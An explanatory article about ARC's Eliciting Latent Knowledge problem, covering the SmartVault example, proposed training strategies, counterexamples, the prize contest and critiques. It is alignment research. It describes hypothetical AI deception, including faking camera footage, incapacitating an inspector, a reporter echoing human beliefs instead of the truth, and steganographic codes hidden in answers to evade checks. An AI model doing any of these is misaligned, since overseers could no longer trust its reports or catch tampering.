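# ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem and the dispute over whether it can be solved

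## What problem did ARC pose, and what would count as solving it?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report facts that it uses internally but that its ordinary outputs do not show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, presented it as an open problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Paul Christiano had founded ARC that April, after leading the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Mark Xu at ARC. They wanted a way to get honest answers from an AI about matters that no human can check, and they rejected any proposal if they could conceive of a single case in which it would fail. None of the strategies in their report met this standard. Christiano left ARC for a US government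 post in 2024 and, as he announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026), now runs it again.

### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an invented building that protects a diamond with a camera and many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room on camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast footage, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

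Some of those sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the footage. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same rating as one that swaps it for a convincing fake, or one that feeds the camera a false picture while a thief takes the diamond. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief, the search will tend to select a plan that fakes the picture.

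More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because an owner who has to keep adding sensors is in a contest with their own AI. A person who walks into the vault to check is just another sensor, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They also do not expect everyone to refrain from building such planners if the planners work well.

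ARC's approach starts from the observation that the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it. In that sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. If the owner could ask it whether the diamond is still in the room and get an honest answer, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

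### A reporter trained on easy questions

The obvious first strategy is to give the predictor a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in human language. People can't train the reporter directly on the hard cases because they don't have reliable answers for them. They can instead have the vault run by a weak AI whose plans they can follow and whose occasional attempts at tampering are easy to spot. They label those episodes, train the reporter to match the labels, and hope that it still answers honestly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

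To find out what else the training might produce, Christiano and colleagues need some assumption about how the predictor works, and they suppose that it reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a picture of the world made of variables and arrows. "Is there a thief in the room?", "Is the camera working?" and "Does the screen show a diamond?" could each be a variable, and an arrow runs from the thief to the camera if the thief's presence changes the odds that the camera works. Each variable comes with probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it (its parents). Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

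P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor fixes the earlier footage and the actions, infers everything else, and outputs its forecast of the later footage. The humans also have a Bayes net, built from different variables. They fix the actions and both the earlier and later footage, and infer whether the diamond is in the room.

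One reporter that fits the labels is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's whole inferred picture into human variables. If the predictor tracks what is at every point (x, y, z) in space, and the human variable for the diamond has values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which value they fall under. Another is the human simulator, which takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the human's inference on them. Its answer is what a person would believe after watching the video.

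The human simulator and the direct translator can give very different answers. Suppose a person facing an unreadable plan assigns a 90% probability to the diamond staying put, 9.9% to an open theft that leaves an empty pedestal on screen, and 0.1% to a theft hidden by a faked picture. The footage shows a diamond, which rules out the open theft and raises the person's confidence that the diamond is there to 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9%. The human simulator reports this figure. But the predictor has calculated that this plan fakes the picture, so the direct translator reports a probability near zero.

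ARC's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), called the mapping between the two models of the world the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what the translating functions should be, or even why such functions should exist, but they can define them in toy worlds. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that evolves by fixed rules. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they have learned to recognise objects such as a moving thing of size five. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid. The direct translator adds up the probability of every history that contains the object's exact cell pattern at the right place and time, while the human simulator extracts the counts and infers from them what a human would. So the honest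 answer can be well defined in at least some cases where training might miss it.

For the question "Is the diamond in the room?", the two reporters compare as follows.

| Case | Camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault traps a thief in plain view | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
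| A weak AI hangs a crooked photograph over the lens during a theft | Crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake, and the labeller misses a clue that the predictor picks up | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| The full-strength SmartVault fakes the picture flawlessly | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters score perfectly on the first three rows, so training on scores alone doesn't favor either. The labels record human judgment, which is mistaken in the fourth row. There the human simulator reproduces the mistake and is marked correct, while the direct translator gives the right answer and is marked wrong. One such error in a million labels is enough to give the human simulator the higher score. The last row never appears in training, so it doesn't affect the scores.

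Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had treated labelling errors as the central obstacle. Christiano and colleagues set them aside for a seemingly sound reason. A training method that favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect would also tolerate a small number of mistakes, and better labelling could aim to keep errors within that limit. A reporter that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Trainers could also penalise an answer only when a human is confident that an alternative is better, or have an AI critic point out what the labeller may have missed. None of these measures helps if the two reporters are still tied when the labels are perfect, so Christiano and colleagues focus on breaking that tie.

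The problem also arises in language models, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Someone asks a model what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers "seven years of bad luck", because text about broken mirrors often continues that way. The same model would probably deny the superstition if asked about it directly (Alexander had not tried). Suppose its developers then train it on true and false answers that they have marked right and wrong. With too few examples, the model may learn to dismiss everything as superstition, including the danger of sticking a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples fix that, but they don't distinguish the rule "tell the truth" from the rule "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true". Once the questioner has marked a single falsehood as right, only the second rule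 fits all the marks. This hardly matters for mirrors, since anyone can look up the answer, but it matters when the model knows more than the people marking its answers, which is when people would most want those answers.

### The builder and the breaker

Identical scores do not prove that training would find the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues claim only that it might, and under their rules that settles the matter. They treat research as a game between a builder and a breaker, and the argument so far has been one round of it:

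1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it was to train the reporter on questions that humans can answer confidently.
2. The breaker describes a test case, filling in only the details that matter: the predictor and the humans both use Bayes nets, but different ones.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case, the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, the human simulator.
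5. The builder can attack this story, either by pressing for details until it contradicts itself or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

If the story doesn't hold up, the breaker has to find another. If it does, the builder can often revise the description of the good reporter, but otherwise must propose a new strategy. ARC hoped to end with either a strategy that nobody could break on paper and that was ready for experiments, or a test case where every strategy anyone could think of failed, which would cast doubt on whether ELK was possible.

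The builder's right to reply limits which counterexamples count. Christiano had described the same way of working earlier, in *My research methodology* (2021), and gave an example of a story that failed, in which an AI predicted the world by simulating physics in full detail. This was impossible because the computer running the simulation was part of the world it had to simulate. A more modest version, in which the AI reasons about some things at a lower level than people do, avoided this problem. Reporters that are merely perverse do not count as counterexamples either. One that answers correctly until 2022 and "banana" from then on would probably be ruled out by ordinary regularizers, which are penalties that steer training towards one kind of model among those that answer equally well.

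The breaker never has to show that the test case is likely. Christiano and colleagues agree that no real neural network will be one large Bayes net, but they argue that parts of its reasoning may well resemble one, and that a strategy that fails on a simple predictor is unlikely to work on a messy one. Critics have disputed whether this is a fair test. ARC nonetheless opened the game to outsiders on the same terms in early 2022. When it announced the contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could still describe a case where each strategy it had considered would fail.

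### What a failure is, and what a solution must do

A breaker wins by showing that the trained model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. That takes three things:

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough that the model can predict what humans would say about almost any hypothetical case, since that fixes what their words mean.
- **Its answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should concern something concrete, and the situation should be a central example, not a borderline one.
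- **It knows that the answer is wrong.** The clearest sign is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The SmartVault's fake diamond fits all three. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly removed it. The breaker may not base a counterexample on a case where it is harder to say whether the diamond was removed, such as a thief replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years.

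This restriction defines narrow ELK, the only version that Christiano and colleagues try to solve. Narrow ELK requires honest answers to questions that humans already understand, in situations where anyone who saw what was happening would agree on the answer. The AI need not teach people new concepts, but it must tell them whether the ordinary explanation of what they see is true. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and he replies "7" because tiny machines in his neurons tipped the choice. In narrow ELK, "chance" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no better account of such choices. But if someone asks Bob for the capital of France and a machine that has replaced part of his brain produces "Paris", then "he learned it at school" is a false explanation. A solution must not give that explanation, though it need not describe the machine.

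ARC compares a solution with what it calls the unaligned benchmark, the model a developer would train without regard for honesty. The builder must supply a modified model that does everything the benchmark does and can also answer a question Q, along with a procedure for training it. Training must use a similar amount of computation. The finished model must run in similar time and, when nobody is asking it anything, do about as well on the original task. When asked Q, it must not give an answer A that it unambiguously knows is worse than some alternative A′. ARC limits computation and running time because developers would have a strong incentive to use rival systems if an honest one were much slower or more expensive. These limits also make the problem much harder, since the builder cannot simply have people study for as long as they need to catch up with the predictor.

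All of this leans on the word "knows", for which Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition. They give a list of signs instead. Call the fact in question Z, for instance whether the diamond is in the room. The case that a model knew A′ was better is strong when:

- Q is plainly about Z, both in this case and in the relevant training examples, and A and A′ are very different answers;
- Z has observable effects that humans roughly understand;
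- the model grasps how humans talk about Z, and answers correctly when humans can work Z out for themselves;
- Z matters to the model's original task, so that the best output would have been different had Z been different;
- some feature of the model's internal computation reliably tracks Z, and the model performs better because of it;
- in this particular case, that same feature makes the model's output more accurate than it would have been if A were the right answer.

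A fake diamond might reflect light differently from the real one, but too slightly for a person to notice. A predictor that gets those pixels right does so because the real diamond is gone, and its forecast would have been less accurate if the diamond had stayed, so it easily meets the last condition. A flawless fake seems harder to fit to that condition, because the footage would look the same either way. The argument that the predictor knows the diamond is gone then has to rest on how it reasoned from the actions to the footage. Christiano and colleagues do not present the listed conditions as necessary, and they leave the final decision to human judgment. They expected to make a lot of progress before relying on judgment became a problem, because they thought anyone could see, in every counterexample they had so far, that the model knew the reported answer was wrong.

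## Which training strategies were proposed, and what counterexample met each?

When an honest and a dishonest reporter earn the same score, a builder can either look for questions on which their scores differ or reward something besides the score. Christiano and colleagues first looked for better questions.

### Better data

In ARC's first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the episode. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the footage. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

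The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator, which checks for every flaw a human could have thought of. If the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would look normal, it must have detected flaw 9, so a reporter with the same abilities can detect it too. If the predictor missed it, the direct translator also answers incorrectly. So the two reporters again perform equally well in training. They give different answers later, when the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting some fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator doesn't report this, because no human operator could have planned it.

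The natural fix is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could run experiments and explain the results until the operators understood the tricks the AI can use. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that the assistants are honest and that existing proposals for training them succeed, including debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge.

Their counterexample is that explaining what the predictor has learned to people could take far more computation than training the predictor. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone can understand it. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC allows little more computation than the ordinary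 predictor needs, so it could run out before the humans learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates these better-informed humans would then get perfect marks and still miss some tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible, but the builder could still answer it by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can with a similar amount of computation.

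Their third attempt, imitative generalization, skips the explanation and searches for the change to the humans' model of the world that would let them, with AI help, make the best predictions. The humans then adopt that change, which should give them the best model that can be found within the budget. The counterexample is ontology mismatch, in which the AI's model consists of concepts that do not match human ones. The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

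An AI could model the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that the mismatch would be so simple. They worried more about messy models that people have no words for, and pointed out that much of what happens inside a large language model was already hard to recognise.

They did not think this ended the matter. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might need perhaps only a few years to find ourselves in it as it ran, even if working out its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands. The right match might be obvious once we saw it. But they lacked an account of how people would recognise it in any model they might be given.

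Others had hoped to catch the tampering with extra evidence. Christiano answered several such ideas, from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar and others, in Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*:

- **Hold some sensors back.** The predictor never has to forecast these sensors, but the labellers see their readings. A human simulator can work out what the extra sensors will show and answer as a person who saw everything would.
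- **Ask about imaginary sensors.** The predictor learns to give the reading of any sensor that someone describes. In training, every sensor it hears about is real. Given a description of one that it knows does not exist, it may simply conclude that something odd is going on with its data.
- **Run new experiments.** An AI designs a test that would expose any tampering. But the test could itself tamper with the room and so produce false evidence.
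- **Look for similar plans.** A covert plan may share its early steps with one that tampers in plain view. But an AI could commit itself to its next 50,000 actions and install a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Any altered version of the plan would then lead to no tampering at all.

One possible fix is to trust only short experiments, since exposing existing tampering should take less work than tampering from scratch. Christiano imagines tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to expose. Tampering that took 200 steps could then be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 2,100 steps would take 200 to expose. Someone in an untouched room could produce signs of tampering in little more than 100 steps, so the most thoroughly corrupted room would look the cleanest. Christiano claimed only that such failures were possible and did not estimate how likely they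 were.

### Penalties on the reporter

ARC came to suspect that better data would never be enough, and that training would have to take account of how the reporter works inside. That means adding a regularizer to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the two reporters score equally well on the questions, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties.

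| Penalty on | Why it might favour the direct translator | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a definition of each human concept, while the simulator needs the whole human model | The predictor's model is so large or strange that the definitions outgrow the human model |
| Computation time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Looking up the answer takes longer than simulating a person |
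| Reliance on "downstream" results | It can answer before the predictor has worked out the footage | The predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true |
| Working with many predictors | Its definitions fit only one predictor, while the simulator works with any that forecasts footage | The simulator memorises its own predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
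| Inconsistency across inputs | The simulator invents a separate story for each case | The simulator anticipates the checks and adjusts its stories to pass them |

The Game of Life shows how the complexity penalty can fail. In ARC's version, people know the moving object of size five by a short rule: it travels diagonally, and active regions emit it on 2% of steps. The direct translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells. A larger object's pattern takes proportionally longer to write down, while the human rule still consists of a size, a direction and a few rates.

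Christiano and colleagues give only these growth rates, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose the direct translator needs one bit for each of the n cells in the square around an object, and the human simulator needs 500 bits for the human model plus another 10 log₂ n bits to write larger numbers into it.

| Square around the object | Direct translator (n bits) | Human simulator (500 + 10 log₂ n bits) |
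|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 540 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 580 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 600 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 700 |

With these figures, the penalty favours the honest reporter for squares up to about 24 cells wide and the simulator for larger ones. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question doesn't solve the problem, because the breaker can make even a single pattern as large as they like.

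Checking a pattern cell by cell also takes longer as the pattern grows, so the time penalty seems to fail in the same way. But the builder can reasonably reply that the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred, while the simulator must start again from the footage. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions never require the simulator to make a very hard inference. Some inferences are certainly hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but these might be too hard for both reporters and so give neither an advantage. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions on which answering honestly would be faster.

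The downstream penalty increases with the reporter's own computation and all the computation behind whatever it reads in the predictor. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator must wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip. The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will think the diamond is safe before it computes whether the theft will happen. A reporter can save computation by answering "safe" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is.

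The cheating reporter can avoid the penalty on working with many predictors by storing a description of its own predictor and making a few spot checks. This adds little to the reporter if the predictor is simple, and even an enormous predictor can be simple, just as the Game of Life has the same three rules however large the grid. A realistic predictor would also need to describe the initial state of the world, including the people in the room, which is far from simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work but did not consider the question settled.

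The consistency check looks for a statistical pattern that human inference produces. Suppose the vault's AI repeatedly reads one spot in its memory. People can notice this, but they don't know it is a step towards corrupting the camera. When it happens, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People give each of these explanations a 1% chance. The human simulator accepts the forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time and splits that probability evenly, giving 25% to tampering, 25% to a real rescue, and almost nothing to both together. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6% of the time. The direct translator has no reason to make the two explanations exclude each other so strongly, so trainers could penalise reporters that do.

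A dishonest reporter could cancel the trace by adding a correlation in the opposite direction. To choose that direction, it has to find out where people's expectations are wrong, and running the vast predictor repeatedly to do this would be slower than answering honestly. The breaker supposes that a model only twice the size of the human one reveals the same errors, so the reporter could find them without running the predictor, which is a trillion times the size of the human model. Christiano and colleagues called their general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and thought it quite possible that some check would make honesty require much less computation than dishonesty.

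Even a penalty that fails might be useful. The reporter that gets around the downstream penalty seems to need direct translation as well as shortcuts. If people learned to do the same task through imitative generalization, with each method in a form they could use, they could later drop the shortcuts and keep direct translation. Christiano and colleagues think the chance of improving the penalties enough for this is below 50%.

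### The prize contest

ARC offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived every counterexample it had listed so far, and $50,000 for one it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, explained in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest was mostly meant to find researchers ARC might hire.

Entrants had to propose a strategy that worked under all of ARC's unfavourable assumptions at once, or show that the assumptions contradicted each other. The predictor's model could be arbitrarily large and strange and yet have a short description, while the human model was simple and easy to simulate. Tampering could be impossible to detect with any later experiment. A strategy could win a prize without solving ELK if it forced the breaker to add one more assumption. Once ARC had found that assumption,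 the strategy was broken.

In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest sum, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if board members had been eligible. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results* (March 2022). Nobody won $50,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had also considered.

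Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, so that a small change in the world never produces a large change in its answers. For example, a thief might put up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of video. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well. To penalise that jump, trainers need a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes its state but reverses the facts it describes, so an honest reporter's answers have to jump as well.

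Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposing to train a sequence of reporters. The first works with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer. Each later reporter works with a slightly stronger predictor and is penalized only for how much it differs from the previous reporter. Adjusting an honest reporter slightly should then always incur a smaller penalty than building a human simulator from scratch. ARC replied that a predictor might acquire a new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking moving objects and later begin to track individual cells, giving them only a little weight at first. The predictor changes gradually, but the honest reporter needs a new set of definitions as soon as the cells have any weight. If those definitions are complex enough, adding a human simulator for the new part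 incurs a smaller penalty than adding the definitions.

The most popular family of proposals began with the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator's answers change only when the footage does. But a reporter can vary its answers at random by using the predictor's state to pick one of the many stories that fit the footage. Entrants therefore proposed rewarding variation that is useful to another AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers.

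Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar proposed a version of this in their *ELK contest submission* (2022). In their design, the part of the system that forecasts the video has to learn about the scene by questioning the reporter. If the reporter passed on only what a human would believe, the forecasts would be less accurate whenever they depended on something humans had missed.

The breaker's counterexample is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter can encode a lot of information in its choice of words, and the other AI can learn the code while the plain meaning of the answers stays false. ARC thought this was almost always possible, and gave only honorable mentions to proposals that steganography defeated. Krakovna and colleagues suggested penalising answers that are long or unpredictable, or that do not sound human.

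ARC then had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in the facts it reports. A question about the far side of the Moon has no bearing on the vault, so the reporter can answer it however the code requires without contradicting itself. Avoiding plainly irrelevant questions would not prevent this, because where tampering is possible, the footage leaves much of the story open, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter can use its answers about that for the code too. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, which is why such proposals won prizes. Krakovna and colleagues agreed that simple penalties do not deal with the general case.

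Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, along with an entrant known as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version would hold enough to answer many questions about the room but too little to reconstruct the footage, so the reporter could not easily work out what a person watching would believe. ARC's counterexample puts the human simulator in the compressor. The compressor works out which possible worlds a person would believe in after seeing the footage, groups them by their answers to the questions, and stores a short code for one group. The code takes less space than an honest summary because it leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

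The crudest form of the compressor, however, would have to go through every possible world. ARC said it was unclear whether this was computationally feasible, but that the proposal did seem to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but relying on them requires a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something closer to human simulation in others.

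## Was the test fair, the problem well posed, and a solution enough?

By the end of the contest, ARC's counterexamples to proposals included reporters that hide codes in their answers and compressors that sort through every possible world. Nobody had shown that a real network would do either, and ARC's rules did not require anyone to. How much such failures count against a strategy depends on why one assumes the worst case.

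### Why assume the worst?

Christiano and colleagues mainly worried that, if AI was advancing quickly, researchers might not have time to replace a method that stopped working. A method that works because AI systems cannot outsmart people may fail soon after the systems can, perhaps without a clear warning. The group therefore wanted a method that would work however large the model grew and whatever it learned.

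They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and they can study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, warned in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. ARC's two reasons support different conclusions. If the worry is that methods will break suddenly, a counterexample matters to the extent that something like it could happen. If the worst case is just easier to think about, the builder can learn something even from a far-fetched counterexample, but it is little evidence that the strategy would fail in practice. A commenter on the post defended the second reason by arguing that the only assumption simpler than the worst case is that the problem never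 comes up.

ARC thought a broken strategy could still be useful. If Christiano and colleagues were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters, using different combinations of the penalties they had already broken, and distrust any plan if even one reporter warned of tampering. A reporter that does well in training and badly afterwards is probably simulating a human, so a warning that no human would have given deserves attention even when the other reporters disagree. This stops working if trainers reward reporters for sounding alarms or for being different. ARC thought such a mixture could plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to do their own learning or searching internally.

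### Is the test too strict?

An obvious objection is that neither neural networks nor people are Bayes nets. One reader of the report noted that hardly anyone trains Bayes nets by gradient descent. ARC answered that it was only imagining what an ordinary neural network might be doing internally. Christiano and colleagues had also tried other kinds of reasoning, such as deduction in propositional logic, and found much the same difficulties.

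Christiano had argued in *My research methodology* that messiness is unlikely to help. A bigger, messier model is more likely to contain some piece with a convenient property, such as a neuron that people can easily interpret, but less likely to have that property in every piece, which a safety method may require. Messiness could still let a method work on larger models before it fails. In a caricature, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works for Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters and for realistic networks with up to 10¹², because most of a real network's parameters would not belong to one unified model. ARC would not be satisfied with that delay, but it might be enough for a developer who needs the method only for the next few models.

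The more serious objection is that ordinary training may be good enough. Christiano and colleagues found that people who were optimistic about alignment tended to hold one of two views. Some expected ELK to be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs, because a reporter trained on easy questions would keep answering honestly, or because some other practical method would work. Others expected trouble only with superintelligent AIs, and hoped that weaker ones, trained on tasks that humans can check piece by piece, would help solve alignment first. Nobody they had spoken to was content to leave the problem unsolved, so that AIs might, for example, build a factory in Tanzania and no human could tell whether it made nanodrones for killing everyone.

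They did not claim to refute either view. They argued that knowing where strategies fail would show what experiments should measure and how far to trust methods such as debate. That seems right, but it leaves the main disagreement open. Whether reporters generalise honestly depends partly on what real networks learn, and showing that a dishonest reporter is conceivable doesn't settle that.

The standard may also be impossible to meet. In *My research methodology*, Christiano called feasibility one of the biggest concerns, and allowed perhaps a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter. His optimism came partly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. In December 2021, he gave worst-case ELK about a 50% chance of being solvable, and a 25% chance of seeing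 enough progress within a year to change the whole picture. His co-authors had different views.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment nonprofit, was apparently less hopeful. A commenter under the report understood MIRI to be quite skeptical that a worst-case solution existed. According to the commenter, MIRI's "visible thoughts" project aimed instead to encourage AI that thinks more like people, which would make ELK easier.

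### Or too concrete?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had nearly the opposite complaint. In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI argued in a post that most alignment plans ignore what he called the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not. Christiano replied in the comments that researchers should find and work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely.

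Wentworth's summary, which he called uncharitable, was that this assumes away the possibility that describing the problem faithfully is the hard part. People who try many approaches notice similar bottlenecks long before they can say exactly what the bottleneck is. Wentworth argued that ignoring this evidence is like insisting that nobody has any idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a phase 3 trial is complete. A detailed failure story about one strategy may also be too narrow to apply to others, and searching for such stories will tend to miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

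Christiano answered that a difficulty was concrete if one could give examples of it, show how it defeats particular approaches, and change one's mind if the examples turned out to be wrong. It did not have to be formal. ARC also looked for patterns behind its failures, but existing strategies failed for much more basic reasons than the sharp left turn. Christiano knew of no strategy that overcame all the concrete difficulties and then failed because of this vaguer one, so the sharp left turn did not look like a pattern that anyone had drawn from failures.

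Christiano illustrated this with an imaginary cryptographer trying to prevent man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly intercepts messages between two people. A skeptic tells the cryptographer that the real difficulty is that security is hard, which gives the cryptographer nothing to fix. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to ARC, because cryptographers have real attacks to learn from and ARC mostly had to invent its own. Christiano accepted that ARC's method would have a problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no concrete story of how, though he had not seen a persuasive argument of this kind. Wentworth still maintained that paying attention to hunches as well as concrete cases uses more of the evidence.

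### An old problem without a definition

Another reader of the report asked how hard ELK could be in the sense of complexity theory, and whether it was decidable, meaning some procedure could always settle it. Nobody can answer either question without a formal statement of the problem, and Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have one until someone had solved ELK. Until then, they relied on failures too clear to dispute.

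This is a reasonable way to reject strategies, since one clear failure is enough. Accepting a strategy is harder, because without a definition nobody can prove that no clear failure remains. Christiano expected only convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful searching for a plausible failure, not a proof of safety.

Christiano had also admitted that the alignment problem's imprecision was a big reason to be more skeptical about it than about other theoretical problems. Nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world the way a computer scientist can write down every point and line of a difficult graph. Cryptography was again the encouraging precedent, because its early researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret and only gradually turned those stories into definitions.

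Underlying ELK is the older question of what happens to a goal stated in terms of an AI's model of the world when the AI replaces that model with a better one. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis". Christiano and colleagues believe he was the first to write about ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones. He proposed using bisimulation, which roughly means pairing the states of two models so that paired states look alike and develop in the same way.

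In ARC's counterexample, the world is in state X, but someone has rigged the sensors to show state Y. The human model predicts exactly those readings from Y, so the pairing that best reproduces the human's expectations matches X with Y, when it should match X with "a situation where the sensors look like Y". De Blanc had not claimed a worst-case solution, so the counterexample was probably no surprise.

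Researchers at MIRI worked on related problems, including how to define goals that depend on the environment itself instead of on observations of it. Jessica Taylor and colleagues suggested learning a measure of distance between possible worlds, such that a world moves only a short distance at a time and nearby worlds respond similarly to every input. Christiano and colleagues liked the intuition but could not turn it into a promising strategy. Wentworth later posed the "pointers problem" of which functions of which variables in the environment, if any, correspond to the hidden variables in an agent's model. Christiano and colleagues considered this essentially the same problem as ontology identification, and said that MIRI's researchers deserved significant credit for seeing its importance long before ARC did.

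ARC's version of the problem is narrower than earlier ones, and Christiano and colleagues considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". Earlier work often sought a translation robust enough to judge actions that take the world into unfamiliar states, whereas ARC wanted answers only in cases as plain as sensor tampering. ARC also posed the problem for a model trained by gradient descent, while earlier authors had usually imagined an agent revising its beliefs. It relied less on the assumption that such a model would contain a recognisable picture of the world.

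The narrow version still needs an account of what an AI should say when its concepts are better than ours. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, or bad air. If ten people fall ill after a party, the AI may say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should not say that miasma was present, even if they look just as ill. Christiano and colleagues would not accept this as a counterexample to a strategy, because miasma is too vague a concept, but it illustrates the behavior they wanted.

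In a clearer example, an AI that sees the world as constantly changing fields should still agree that a chair is the one someone sat on a minute ago. But if somebody has swapped the chair for an identical one, the AI must not say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. ARC could leave open what counts as "the same chair", as long as the AI does not give a false explanation of why the chair looks the same.

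### From honest answers to good decisions

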